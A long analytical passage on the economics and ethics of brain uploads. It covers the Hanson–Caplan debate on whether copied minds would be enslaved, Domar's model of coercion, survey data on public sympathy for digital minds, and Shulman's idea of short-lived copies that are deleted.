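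To support his case, Hanson wrote that slaves had usually been a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen, who admitted he had no idea what an em was, corrected him on several points. Slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. To Hanson's estimate that 1–2% of slave babies had white fathers, Bradley Hansen replied that nobody knows the figure, and that 10% of former slaves told Black interviewers their father was white. He also objected to counting indentured servants, who signed away their labour for a fixed time, as temporary slaves.

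Hansen's remark about credit bears most directly on uploads. Hanson had wondered why southern owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors, and suggested that credit markets might have failed. Hansen answered that the South had well-developed credit markets, which planters used to buy slaves. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because lending to a planter is different from lending to a slave who wants to buy herself. But it favours Hanson's other explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations, and he and Caplan agree about that kind of work.

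Whether slavery has been rare also depends on what counts as slavery. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) write that for most of human history the bulk of labour transactions relied on force or the threat of it. They include serfdom, in which peasants owed work or dues to a lord. Some of the limits on slavery also wouldn't apply to uploads. Hanson notes that most slaves were captives of war, and that slave populations usually shrank between wars because raising children was too slow an investment. Uploads could be copied without capturing or raising anyone, so his case has to rest on whether slavery is profitable.

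### When it pays to own a worker

Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) gives the standard economic account of when slavery is profitable, starting from Russian history. In the 16th century Moscow was fighting long wars and paid many of its soldiers with land, expecting them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But Russia had plenty of land and few people. A peasant whose landlord demanded too much could move to another estate or to newly conquered territory, so landlords had to compete for workers and had little left over. The government responded by restricting the peasants' right to move, and by the middle of the 17th century they were serfs. In Domar's simplest model, a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three.

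He also worked out when an owner would free a slave. It isn't enough that free people work better. The owner compares the output he loses by keeping her enslaved with the money he saves, and frees her only if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s

where P_f and P_s are the output of a free worker and of a slave, W_f is the free wage, and W_s is the cost of keeping a slave, supervision included. When wages are high, the right-hand side is large, and slavery can survive even if it's quite inefficient. When population growth pushes the wage down to subsistence, the right-hand side shrinks to almost nothing. A free worker then costs hardly more than a slave and is probably less trouble. Owning people becomes pointless, and they go free "provided they stay poor".

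Hanson expects copying to push upload wages down in this way. The figures in the next table are invented. They are based on the assumption that competition makes a free lawyer's hourly wage equal to the value of what she produces in an hour, so her employer breaks even.

| Per hour of work | Lawyers scarce | Near subsistence, coercion lowers output by 1% | Near subsistence, coercion raises output by 5% |
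|---|---|---|---|
| Free wage | $50.00 | $10.10 | $10.10 |
| Output of an owned lawyer | $45.00 | about $10.00 | about $10.61 |
| Upkeep | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Supervision | $5.00 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Owner's gain or loss | +$30.00 | about −$0.05 | about +$0.56 |

In the first column, an owned lawyer produces 10% less than a free one, and her owner still gains $30 an hour. He would profit even if slavery cut her output by two-thirds. At a free wage of $10.10, a loss of just over half of one percent is enough to make owning her unprofitable. Supervision must also cost very little at that wage, because the $5 an hour in the first column would be many times the owner's potential gain.

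Near subsistence, the dispute depends on whether coercion raises output, and even a small effect could decide which system survives. Suppose a free lawyer produces one unit of work an hour, with a running cost of $10, and an owner spends $10.05 an hour on a coerced lawyer. If coercion raises output by 5%, the owner's cost is about $9.57 a unit. As more owners used coercion, the price of legal work would fall towards $9.57, and free lawyers couldn't cover their running costs. If coercion lowers output by 1%, the owner's cost is about $10.15 a unit, and free lawyers charging $10.10 take his clients.

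The same arithmetic is a problem for Hughes, who wanted to limit copying to keep wages up. If the limit held the wage at $50, an owner could again make $30 an hour from a slave, so the limit would also require a well-enforced ban on owning uploads.

Evidence from serfdom broadly supports Domar. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie studied 11,349 Bohemian villages in 1757 and found that landlords used more coercion where land was plentiful relative to labour, though the effect weakened as the ratio of land to labour rose. But Domar stressed that scarce labour would lead to serfdom only if the government also sided with landowners. He admitted that his hypothesis couldn't explain why serfdom didn't return to England after the Black Death made labour scarce.

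### Does fear make people work better?

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. Pain and close supervision can make people dig faster, but they are much worse at making people careful, partly because strong emotions such as anger can improve physical performance but not mental performance. Slave owners therefore tended to use pain and supervision for effort-intensive work and rewards for care-intensive work. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Even rowing a galley, a stock example of labour under the whip, required skilled rowers when the oars were arranged in the best way.

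Fenoaltea also looked at how much damage a resentful slave could do. On an American plantation, the property a careless or hostile worker could ruin was worth about a quarter of the average slave's price. The vines that a Roman slave tended were worth about five times his price. Fenoaltea's sources suggest that Roman owners freed slaves at roughly ten times the American rate. That fits his theory, although Rome and the American South differed in many other ways, including race.

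An upload lawyer could do her owner even more damage than the Roman vine-dresser could. In the example where coercion raises output, her owner gains 56 cents an hour. If one copy deliberately left a flaw in a contract and it cost the firm $1 million, the loss would cancel the gain from about 1.8 million hours of coerced work, or some 900 working years. Copies of one person in the same situation may also make the same decision, so the firm could face a hundred such flaws.

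Caplan's third step, that ignorance is the only selfish reason for treating slaves well, therefore goes too far. Ignorance is one such reason, and there is evidence for it. *Slavery and Information* (2013) finds that in both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves were more likely to be freed if their masters had trouble observing their work. But even an owner who knew exactly what an enslaved lawyer could do would have a selfish reason to treat her well, because terror could impair her thinking.

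The theoretical case for coercion is stronger than Hanson's reply suggests. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker's effort a is the probability that her project succeeds, and her employer pays her only if it does. Before making an offer, he can spend money on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusing worse for her, such as guards, confiscated papers or a friendly judge. If guns make refusing worse for her by g, he can cut the wage he promises for success by g. He pays that wage with probability a, so one more unit of guns saves him a on average, and he keeps adding guns until the last unit costs him a.

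Guns are therefore worth more to the employer when the worker works hard, and hard work costs him less when he has guns. In this model, coercion always raises effort and always harms the worker more than it benefits the employer, because guns cost money and can push effort beyond the point where the extra output is worth the strain.

This supports Caplan on effort, but the model leaves out what Hanson worries about most. Success depends only on effort, and fear doesn't impair anyone's judgment. The model also has no upkeep, so the employer can pay an unlucky worker nothing, whereas an upload's owner has to pay for her hardware whether she succeeds or not. When Acemoglu and Wolitzky let workers choose which skills to learn, coerced workers avoid skills that are useful only to their present employer, because a more productive worker attracts more coercion. They even gain by sabotaging his equipment.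 An owner of uploads could avoid part of this problem by copying a lawyer who trained while she was free, but it would return as soon as the law changed and the copies had to learn something new.

Caplan's main evidence that terror works in complex jobs is the Soviet bomb. He says labour camps had low output because their purpose was to crush enemies, whereas Stalin wanted a bomb and got one fast. But the Soviet scientists also had patriotic motives, privileges and spies' reports on the American design. The Americans, whose scientists could resign, had built theirs in about three years with nothing to copy. The Soviet bomb is therefore evidence that frightened people can do brilliant work, but not that fear improved their work.

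John Hare, an Econlib reader, offered a single anecdote as evidence on the other side. He had employed the same man twice, first as a prisoner on work release who could be sent back to jail over any complaint, and later as a free man. The man did better work when free. Uploads would allow the same comparison on a large scale, because an owner could start two identical copies on the same task, threaten one and pay the other. Competing firms would soon learn which jobs fear improves, and they would use it in those jobs unless the law forbade it.

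### What changes when the worker is a copy

Trials on copies are the most original part of Caplan's argument, and they would work for routine tasks. If every copy reviews the same kind of lease, the owner knows from the trial how long it should take and how many errors to expect. He learns less from a trial about a task nobody has done before. Peter McCluskey, another of Caplan's readers, objected that the information stays useful only if the work is uniform over long stretches of an upload's subjective time. Copies also become less alike as they learn different things. The owner could have a second copy repeat some of the work as a check, but repeating one hour in every 200 would cost 5 cents per hour worked, which is the whole supervision budget in the example.

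A commenter on Hanson's post at Overcoming Bias suggested raising one upload in a very harsh environment and then copying her. Every copy would remember the punishments, so the owner would need to punish only the original and could bluff from then on. Threats would take far less effort than on a plantation, where each slave had to learn to be afraid, but fear would be no more useful for careful work.

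Hanson expects escape to be harder. He also thinks well-designed computers can be secure against theft, though Caplan disputes that. An upload can't run into the woods, but she might send a copy of herself out over a network. The copy would need somewhere to run and someone to pay for it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers coerce workers more when their alternatives are worse. They use this to explain why serfdom declined in western Europe, where peasants could flee to towns, but tightened in the east, where towns were few and weak. An upload whose only alternative is deletion is in the worst position. A country or charity that gave hardware to fugitives might therefore help uploads who stayed with their owners more than the few who escaped.

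A human owner would struggle to supervise uploads that run much faster than he does. McCluskey calculated that an owner who checked on his uploads once a day would see them about once every three or four of their years, like a shipowner whose crew is away on a long voyage. Senior managers who ran faster still might work for thousands of years between visits. The owner could appoint upload overseers who run as fast as the workers, but he would have the same trouble checking on them, and McCluskey expects them to sympathise with other uploads. An AI system could monitor the workers at full speed, but an AI good enough to judge an upload lawyer's work might often be able to do that work itself, which would make the lawyer unnecessary.

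Caplan and Hanson disagreed most about how docile uploads would be. Hanson challenged Caplan to check the claims on five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and Caplan judged 80% of them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson traced half of their real disagreements to Caplan's picture of "robot-like" uploads who never argue with each other, form groups only on command and have no personality in the human sense. Hanson said the most productive people he knew were nothing like that, and asked Caplan to name some who were.

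In Overcoming Bias' *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson argued to Caplan that free workers would have the advantage over slaves. He reasoned that owners would put docility ahead of other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, in which case slavery would be a bad way to run a business. Owners who did insist on docility would get workers who lack initiative and can't persuade anyone.

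The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because an owner of uploads needs only one person who is both capable and docile. If one excellent lawyer in a thousand is creative in her work and obedient to her boss, he can copy her and ignore the rest. Hanson made the same point in 1994, when he predicted that lenders would seek out capable people with "pliable" values. Caplan is probably right that owners would select for obedience, but the uploads wouldn't necessarily have little personality, since a woman who does whatever her employer asks can still quarrel with her sister.

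Docility also undermines the rest of Caplan's argument. In his reply to Hanson's post, he said that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources torturing and scaring them. But then the threats in his fourth step are unnecessary. And if the lawyer gladly works for her running cost, she is as cheap to hire as to own. Whether she is a slave is a separate question from whether her agreement should count when someone picked her because she would agree.

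### The first uploads

Caplan's second step is about who has power at the start. Hanson answers in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either expect decent treatment afterwards or be killed against their will. He expects the first volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery, who would surely demand guarantees.

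This is a good reason to think the first uploads would be promised fair treatment, but not that anyone would keep those promises. The company could go bankrupt and its creditors could sell the files, or a thief could copy them. The original would no longer be alive to complain, and the upload could go to court only if the law recognised her. Hanson also expects companies to start scanning the most promising young children soon after the first volunteers, and a child can't negotiate guarantees.

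Caplan's first step is that he expects people to treat uploads worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. Whether the law would protect uploads depends partly on whether he is right. His evidence is that viewers' feelings change in *Twilight Zone* episodes when someone turns out to be a machine. This is thin support for a forecast about legislation, and surveys are a better guide to public sympathy.

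His fifth step, that human control would last, has some support from Domar. In Domar's account, serfdom can continue long after the labour shortage that caused it has passed, and some owners may keep slaves for prestige or because they find them more reliable than hired workers. Owning an upload would be most profitable at the beginning, when only a few exist and each can earn $50 an hour. That is also when the law is least likely to have settled their legal status. If a legislature let people own uploads then, the copies would still be slaves even if copying later drove the owners' profits down to a few cents an hour.

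## Would people regard an upload as a person? The surveys

Caplan was guessing about public sympathy when he compared uploads to video game characters. Psychologists and pollsters have since asked several thousand people, mostly Americans, questions that bear on his guess. Their surveys measure three attitudes: whether people approve of uploading, whether they care what happens to the mind it produces, and whether they want the law to protect that mind. These attitudes can differ. Someone who finds uploading repugnant may still think it wrong to torture an upload, just as someone who opposes human cloning needn't want to hurt a cloned child.

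### Approval of the technology

The Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo has led most of the research on whether people find uploading morally acceptable. *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018) reports that participants in Finland disapproved of uploading a human consciousness whether it went into a computer, an android or a chimpanzee. In an American sample, religious people were more negative, and men were more positive than women until the researchers controlled for interest in science fiction. People who were troubled by death, or who condemned suicide, approved more, possibly because they saw uploading as an escape from death.

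*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021) linked approval of mind upload to Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. According to PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), the 1,007 participants also judged 12 moral dilemmas. The link remained after the researchers controlled for each person's willingness to sacrifice one individual for the greater good. The study measured approval, not willingness to volunteer, but if manipulative people were also the first to volunteer for scanning, Hanson's economy could fill up with copies of them.

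In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) found the least approval of mind uploading among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own existence mattered.

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, put two questions about uploading to 1,099 US adults in 2023. In one, respondents placed themselves on a scale between the opinion that uploads could use fewer resources, live longer and be more intelligent, and the opinion that they would no longer be truly human and would neglect the real world. In the other, they rated how far they agreed that people should be able to upload their minds once the technology exists. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the response as general opposition. Neither question was about how to treat someone who had already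 been uploaded.

### Do people think an upload would have feelings?

The most direct evidence comes from Ladak and Caviola's *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports five experiments with 3,455 participants in total. In the main experiment, just over 1,000 Americans imagined living in 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on an hour-long video call. She was warm, a little shy at first, and talked about her life and dreams. The participants then learned that she was an AI designed to be indistinguishable from a human.

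Participants rated the extent to which Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human have real feelings, on a scale from 0 to 100. Caviola says in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM podcast interview, that the human scored close to 100, the chimpanzee a bit less, the ant about 45 and ChatGPT about 10. Each participant read one of six versions of Emma's story. The first five build on one another, and the last gives her a human past.

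| What the version adds | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the video call | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| A year of daily contact and a strong emotional bond | Higher, but still below the ant |
| She is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
| She has a lifelike robot body | Level with the ant |
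| She is a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons replaced with chips, one at a time | Above the ant, but nearer to it than to the chimpanzee |

The brain-copy version is closest to an upload, but its result probably overstates how readily people would regard a real upload as a person. Its participants were also told that every expert was convinced and that Emma was a close friend. Experts would disagree about a real upload, and most of the people deciding her future would never have spoken to her.

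The version with the childhood friend is almost the same as Chalmers's thought experiment about gradual replacement. It raised the ratings more than anything else, so a shared past seems to matter. But in that version Emma keeps her own body, and there is only one of her. None of the stories describes the kind of upload Hanson expects, which exists in thousands of copies after the scan destroyed the original brain.

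Individual ratings also varied widely. Many participants rated even the most human-like Emma very low, and many rated her very high. An average of 45 could mean that the public is unsure, or that half see a person and half see a machine. Ladak and Caviola's results look more like the second case, which would make political disputes over uploads much angrier.

People may also reject a survey's premises. In another online study, researchers asked 400 Americans to imagine "digital humans" whose brains and bodies a computer simulates in exact detail, and told them that these beings could suffer as much as biological humans. On a scale where a typical human is 100, participants still rated the digital humans' capacity to suffer at 54 on average, compared with 87 for chimpanzees. They rated the badness of harming a digital human at 44, and of harming a chimpanzee at 84.

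Those opinions weren't very firm. After four rounds of conversation with an AI model that argued for the digital humans, the rating for harming one rose from 44 to 57. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. If a few minutes of argument can raise sympathy that much, a company that owns uploads could presumably pay for arguments that lower it.

### Sympathy and legal rights

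The Sentience Institute's main survey, AIMS, is the longest-running source on sympathy for digital minds. In the 2021 wave, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), 1,232 US adults rated their moral concern for various kinds of AI. On a five-point scale, their concern averaged 3.33 for exact digital copies of human brains and 2.46 for AI characters in video games. So Americans show more concern for brain copies when they compare the two directly, whereas Caplan's analogy suggests they would put both on the same level.

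Most of the survey's other questions were about sentient AI in general, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. The percentages leave out people who had no opinion.

| Statement | Share who agreed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Sentient AIs need protection from people who would deliberately inflict pain on them | 82% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AIs | 59% |
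| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37% |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80% |

The 80% who want AIs to be subservient and the 82% who want to protect them from pain must be largely the same people. Of the six control rights, they would take away an owner's power over pain but leave the power over actions, which is roughly how people think about horses. Support for legal rights barely changed over the next two years and was 38% in 2023.

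In the newest survey wave, from late 2024, 66% of a representative sample of 1,099 US adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The institute has defined "robots/AIs" to include virtual copies of human brains, so such a ban, read literally, would cover conscious uploads, though few respondents can have had uploads in mind. Someone could also support a ban out of sympathy, to avoid creating minds that people might mistreat.

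Much of the other research in this field recruits participants through Prolific, an online platform. For the same report, the institute also gave its questions to 1,510 Prolific users. They expressed less moral concern for AI than the representative sample did, even after the researchers adjusted for age, politics and other differences. Studies that rely on Prolific may therefore somewhat understate the public's concern.

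In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults how the law should treat sentient AI and eight other groups, including corporations, animals, the environment and people who will live in the far future. For each group, participants said how much legal protection it should have, whether it should count as a legal person, and whether it should have standing (the right to bring a lawsuit). About a third would give sentient AI personhood and standing in at least some cases.

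Participants answered on the assumption that the AI can feel pleasure and pain, so doubts about its consciousness can't fully explain the result. Even if scientists proved that uploads are conscious, many people would apparently still oppose letting them sue. People might be more willing to grant that right to an upload than to a "sentient AI", since an upload remembers being a citizen and may have a spouse who wants her back, but Martínez and Winter didn't ask about that case.

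### What the experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025 about computer systems that are conscious and have at least a typical human's capacity for welfare, a definition that covers both AI and brain simulations. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that somebody will create one by 2050. According to Caviola, only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible at all.

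The experts thought a brain simulation more likely to be conscious than a system built by machine learning, but they expected machine learning to produce the first digital mind. If they are right, people will have argued about AI rights for years before anyone meets an upload. That could help uploads if the public has by then grown used to the idea of a mind in a computer, or hurt them if legislators have already passed a law that nothing running on a computer is a person.

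The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected that, within ten years of the first digital mind, about half of citizens would support basic protection from harm and about a third would support wider civil rights. Roughly a third of Americans already favour legal rights for sentient AI, so the experts did not expect support for rights to grow much.

These forecasts are not very reliable. People who study digital minds may do so because they already believe in them, although Caviola says a separate survey of AI researchers, recruited from conference papers, gave similar answers. Some of the 67 were also reluctant to give numbers and had to be pressed for a best guess.

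### When mistreatment pays

Survey respondents gave up no income by saying that sentient AIs deserve respect, but an owner of uploads would have to give up income to treat them with respect.

Caviola, Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis tested whether people would harm a chatbot for a small payment. Caviola told PRISM that a representative sample of Americans chatted with a version of ChatGPT that claimed to be conscious. In each of three rounds, they could press a button to harm it and earn an extra five cents. If they did, it begged them to stop. Most participants rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, yet on average participants pressed the button only 1.4 times out of three. Many explained that they didn't think it could suffer but didn't want to be the kind of person who would harm it.

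This is encouraging for uploads, because it suggests that even people who think nobody is there to be hurt show some restraint. But the average participant gave up only about eight cents. With the invented figures from the dispute about slavery, the owner of a scarce upload lawyer gains $30 for every hour she works. He can also avoid her pleas by hiring a manager to read them or by editing her so that she doesn't complain. And a participant who spared the chatbot faced no competitors, whereas a firm that treats its uploads well may lose clients to one that doesn't.

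Researchers often compare the likely treatment of digital minds with the treatment of farm animals. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (2025) uses the animal case to identify psychological, social and economic influences on whether people think a machine has a mind. Caviola points out that people agree pigs are conscious but still treat them badly. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, 47% of US adults said they would support a ban on slaughterhouses. In the institute's 2024 sample, 90% ate meat. If both figures hold for the country as a whole, more than a third of American adults would support a ban on slaughterhouses and also eat meat. Some of them probably hadn't thought through what a ban would mean, and survey questions about uploads have the same problem.

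Profiting from a creature can also change what people believe about it. In 2010 the psychologist Steve Loughnan and two colleagues gave participants either dried beef or dried nuts to eat, and those who ate the beef then expressed less moral concern for animals. Having a pension invested in upload companies might reduce people's concern for uploads even more.

Today's opinions may not last. Caviola warns that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Someone who gives Emma a 10 in a questionnaire might feel differently after working beside her for a year.

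### Is Caplan right about sympathy?

The surveys support Caplan's claim that most people wouldn't see an upload as fully human, at least among Americans today. On average, they think a copied brain is about as capable of feeling as an ant, and that harming a digital human is much less bad than harming a chimpanzee. But Caplan's video game comparison overstates the claim, and despite the low average, a large minority would see an upload as a person.

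His prediction of slavery also depends on his assumption that neither morality nor law would restrain the owners. The owners he describes rely on threats of pain, but about four in five Americans with an opinion want to protect sentient AIs from people who inflict pain on purpose. If voters felt the same about uploads, a law against torturing them would be popular, though a law against owning them would struggle to win a majority. But these Americans want to protect minds that can feel, and most people doubt that an upload can. An owner charged with cruelty could therefore argue that the upload feels nothing, and many jurors would be inclined to believe him.

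## Copies made for one task and then deleted

Hanson calls a copy made for one short task a "spur". Caplan's slave owner starts copies of a lawyer, threatens them, and sees how hard they can work. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how a "superorganism", a group of related uploads who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, could get more work out of the same lawyer without threatening anyone. Unlike an employer of humans, such a group can stop a worker as soon as she begins to tire and restart her from a copy saved when she was fresh.

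### Restarting from the best moment

People work much worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all while asleep. A superorganism would regularly save an uploaded lawyer's state and find the moment from which she works best, such as 9:30 a.m. after a good night's sleep. For each short job, the group would start a copy from that moment, delete her when the job was done, and start the next copy on the same hardware, just as rested. Shulman expected this to increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

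In this invented example, an upload works 8 hours a day at an average of 70% of her peak, equivalent to 5.6 hours at her peak. Her hardware runs 24 hours a day because she also needs it to sleep and relax. If the group instead uses that hardware to run one-hour copies at their peak, it gets 24 peak hours a day, about 4.3 times as much. It also deletes 24 copies a day, or 8,760 a year. The table assumes that hardware costs $1 an hour.

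| | 8-hour day | 12-hour day | Hourly restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak hours of work per day | 5.6 | 8.4 | 24 |
| Hardware cost per peak hour | $4.29 | $2.86 | $1.00 |
| Deletions per year | 0 | 0 | 8,760 |

Hanson expects uploads to work a 12-hour day. Compared with that schedule, restarting cuts costs by a factor of 2.9, which fits his estimate that spurs save "a factor of two or three".

A copy who needs time to read the file is less productive. If reading takes 15 minutes of each hour, the 24 peak hours fall to 18. If it takes more than 46 minutes, the group would do better with an ordinary worker on an 8-hour day. Shulman proposes saving the lawyer again after she has done the reading. One copy could spend a day learning about a company that is about to be sold, and then 200 copies of her, who all remember that day, could each check one of the company's contracts.

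In some jobs, deleting the copy afterward would protect confidential information. A copy of an auditor could read a company's secret accounts and report only whether they are in order, and the company would then delete her. Hanson suggests that police copies could search private records and report only crimes. He also describes a "safe" for two people who disagree. Each puts a copy inside, one copy shows the other confidential evidence, and only a yes or no comes out.

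### Teaching many copies and keeping the best

Restarting raises output once, but better training can keep raising it. A superorganism could start thousands of copies of the lawyer, teach them in different ways and test them all. It would save the copy who did best as the template for the next round and delete the others. If each round made the lawyer 5% more productive, 15 rounds would double her productivity. With 1,000 copies in each round, the superorganism would delete about 15,000 copies in the process.

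Some of the winners would only have been lucky, so the group would have to test them more than once. Some teaching methods would work on anybody, while others would suit only this lawyer. Shulman thinks superorganisms have a bigger advantage the more the methods depend on the individual, presumably because a rival clan can't borrow them.

He also imagines groups changing the brain model to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these experiments to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. A copy with a damaged mind has grounds to complain about the life she was given, however short it is. A trainee who is deleted after six months of study and a failed exam also loses much more than a lawyer who is deleted after an hour's work on a lease.

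### Deleting copies before their loyalties drift

Every copy starts with the template's loyalties, so a group can test the template thoroughly, for instance by staging situations that tempt her to betray it, and then rely on all her copies. But the copies change as they have new experiences. If the group replaces each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state, none of them runs long enough to change her mind.

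Shulman thinks a government could staff its police, army and bureaucracy with such copies, perhaps with one to watch each of the other residents. This could protect a liberal constitution, but it could also make a dictatorship permanent by removing the usual hope that some of the guards will eventually stop obeying.

### Why uploads who refuse deletion would lose their work

Suppose competition has pushed the price of legal work close to the cost of running an upload. A lawyer who refuses deletion and works an 8-hour day has to charge $4.29 for a peak hour's work to cover her hardware, which costs $24 a day. A superorganism can charge $1. If she matches that price, she earns $5.60 a day. Running more slowly would make her savings last longer but wouldn't make her competitive, because it would reduce her output and her costs by the same proportion.

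A much smaller advantage would be enough. If superorganisms were only 10% more productive than she is, and competition between them brought the price down to their costs, she would earn about $21.80 a day and still owe $24. Shulman concludes that superorganisms of one kind or another could make up most of the upload population in an unregulated market. Nobody would have to force the other uploads to accept deletion, because they would run out of money. A ban in one country might not last if countries without one grew much faster.

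Uploads who refuse deletion would keep the jobs that depend on a long memory. A client may want a lawyer who remembers how the last three disputes went, but a spur, a copy made for one task, loses everything she learned when she is deleted.

### A death or a forgotten afternoon?

A copy in one of Shulman's superorganisms could accept deletion without being a fanatic, because some people already hold a view of survival on which a deleted copy loses very little. The view's best-known defender is the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica of him on Mars. One day the scanner leaves the man on Earth alive but damages his heart, so he has a few days to live while his replica has another forty years. Parfit thinks the man's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would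 think them nearly as bad as ordinary death. In his view, it matters that somebody will have the man's memories, character and intentions, and the replica has nearly all of them.

In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) admits that if he were the man on Earth, he would find it hard to believe that being destroyed and replicated is as good as ordinary survival. He points out that the claim also implies that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated.

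Another of Parfit's cases is closer to a spur's situation. *Personal identity and division* (Speaks 2018) quotes his description of a sleeping pill that lets a person stay awake for an hour but erases their memory of the second half. The person won't remember anything they think or decide in that half hour, so they have to leave a note if they want to act on a decision the next day. Parfit had taken such pills, and once found a letter under his razor that he had no memory of writing. People don't find the idea of taking such a pill terrifying. A spur who reports her results before she stops seems in a similar position.

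Hanson makes the same point with his comparison to a forgotten party, and in *The Age of Em* he says uploads would see the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember". Selection would probably favour uploads who think this way, even if they were wrong, because uploads who don't mind deletion are cheaper to employ.

Both comparisons assume that someone wakes up the next morning. Hanson's typical spur splits off from an upload who lives on to the next day. In the example with hourly restarts, there may be no such upload. Each copy of the lawyer stops after an hour, so unless she is also running somewhere else, no version of her lives through more than one hour of the day. This is much worse than forgetting an afternoon. Shulman himself says that a soldier might be willing to die for her country a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects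 and commitments.

The length of the copy's life also matters, because the psychological connections that Parfit cares about come in degrees. A copy who has run for an hour is almost the same as the lawyer at 9:30, but one who has run for six months has new skills, new friendships and perhaps new opinions that nobody else will carry on.

Philosophers disagree about the simpler cases. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 35% of 1,575 philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives teletransportation, and 40% thought that the person dies. Asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27% of 1,016 chose survival and 54% chose death. Shulman cited the 2009 survey, in which slightly more philosophers chose survival than death. PhilPapers warns against comparing the two surveys' results directly because they come from different populations.

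Even the philosophers who chose survival might not think that a deleted copy survives in the other copies. Weber (2025) argues in *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* that one person could plausibly become several distinct people. If he is right, the lawyer might survive as every one of her copies, but the copies are different people after they split. A copy who is about to be deleted therefore can't expect to live on herself, even if the lawyer will.

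*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If each is a new person, the hourly restarts create 8,760 people a year who live for an hour each. Over 80 years, that would mean about 700,000 deaths, compared with one in an ordinary human life of that length. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a mature mind with such a short life may have an especially strong claim to more time or other compensation. Each copy could live for a very long time, as other people do, and already has plans and people she loves.

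Honouring the claim by giving every copy started in one year a year at full speed would take 8,760 times as much hardware as the work did. A government that recognised the claim would in practice have to limit how many of these copies anyone could start.

But the group can get the extra output without deleting the copies, as long as they free up the hardware. Hanson thinks uploads could afford to save an archive copy every five minutes of experience, so saving each spur at the end of her hour should be affordable too. The group could also retire her to a very slow speed. If the cost of running an upload is proportional to her speed, all of one year's spurs could run at a millionth of normal speed on less than 1% of one worker's hardware. Each would experience only about half a minute a year, but somebody could speed her up later, which would be impossible if she had been deleted.

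### Hanson's criticism

In his 2011 response to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson did not object to the short-lived copies, but he doubted that they would need to be devoted to a superorganism.

He argued that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and less efficient farmers lost out to better ones, even though they shared no common purpose. Uploads have the further advantage that they can agree to the terms of a copy's life before it begins. The copy would start with certain resources, and her life would end when she could no longer pay for it. Uploads would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, so using them within a clan would add little expense.

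This explains how to stop a copy, since whoever controls the hardware can switch her off, but it is a weaker explanation of why she would work well. A copy with 50 minutes left can't do much with a wage, and threatening to fire her is pointless. If she cares about the lawyer she came from or the clan's reputation, she has a reason to read the lease carefully. If she doesn't, she might prefer to spend the time relaxing. Contracts for spurs therefore seem to need some of the shared concern that Hanson wanted to do without, although caring about one's own clan is much easier than being devoted to a superorganism.

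Hanson also argued that restarting everyone from one central upload would greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to their different jobs, and what they learn may be hard to merge into a single mind. The group would then depend on an all-rounder who is worse at each job than a specialist.

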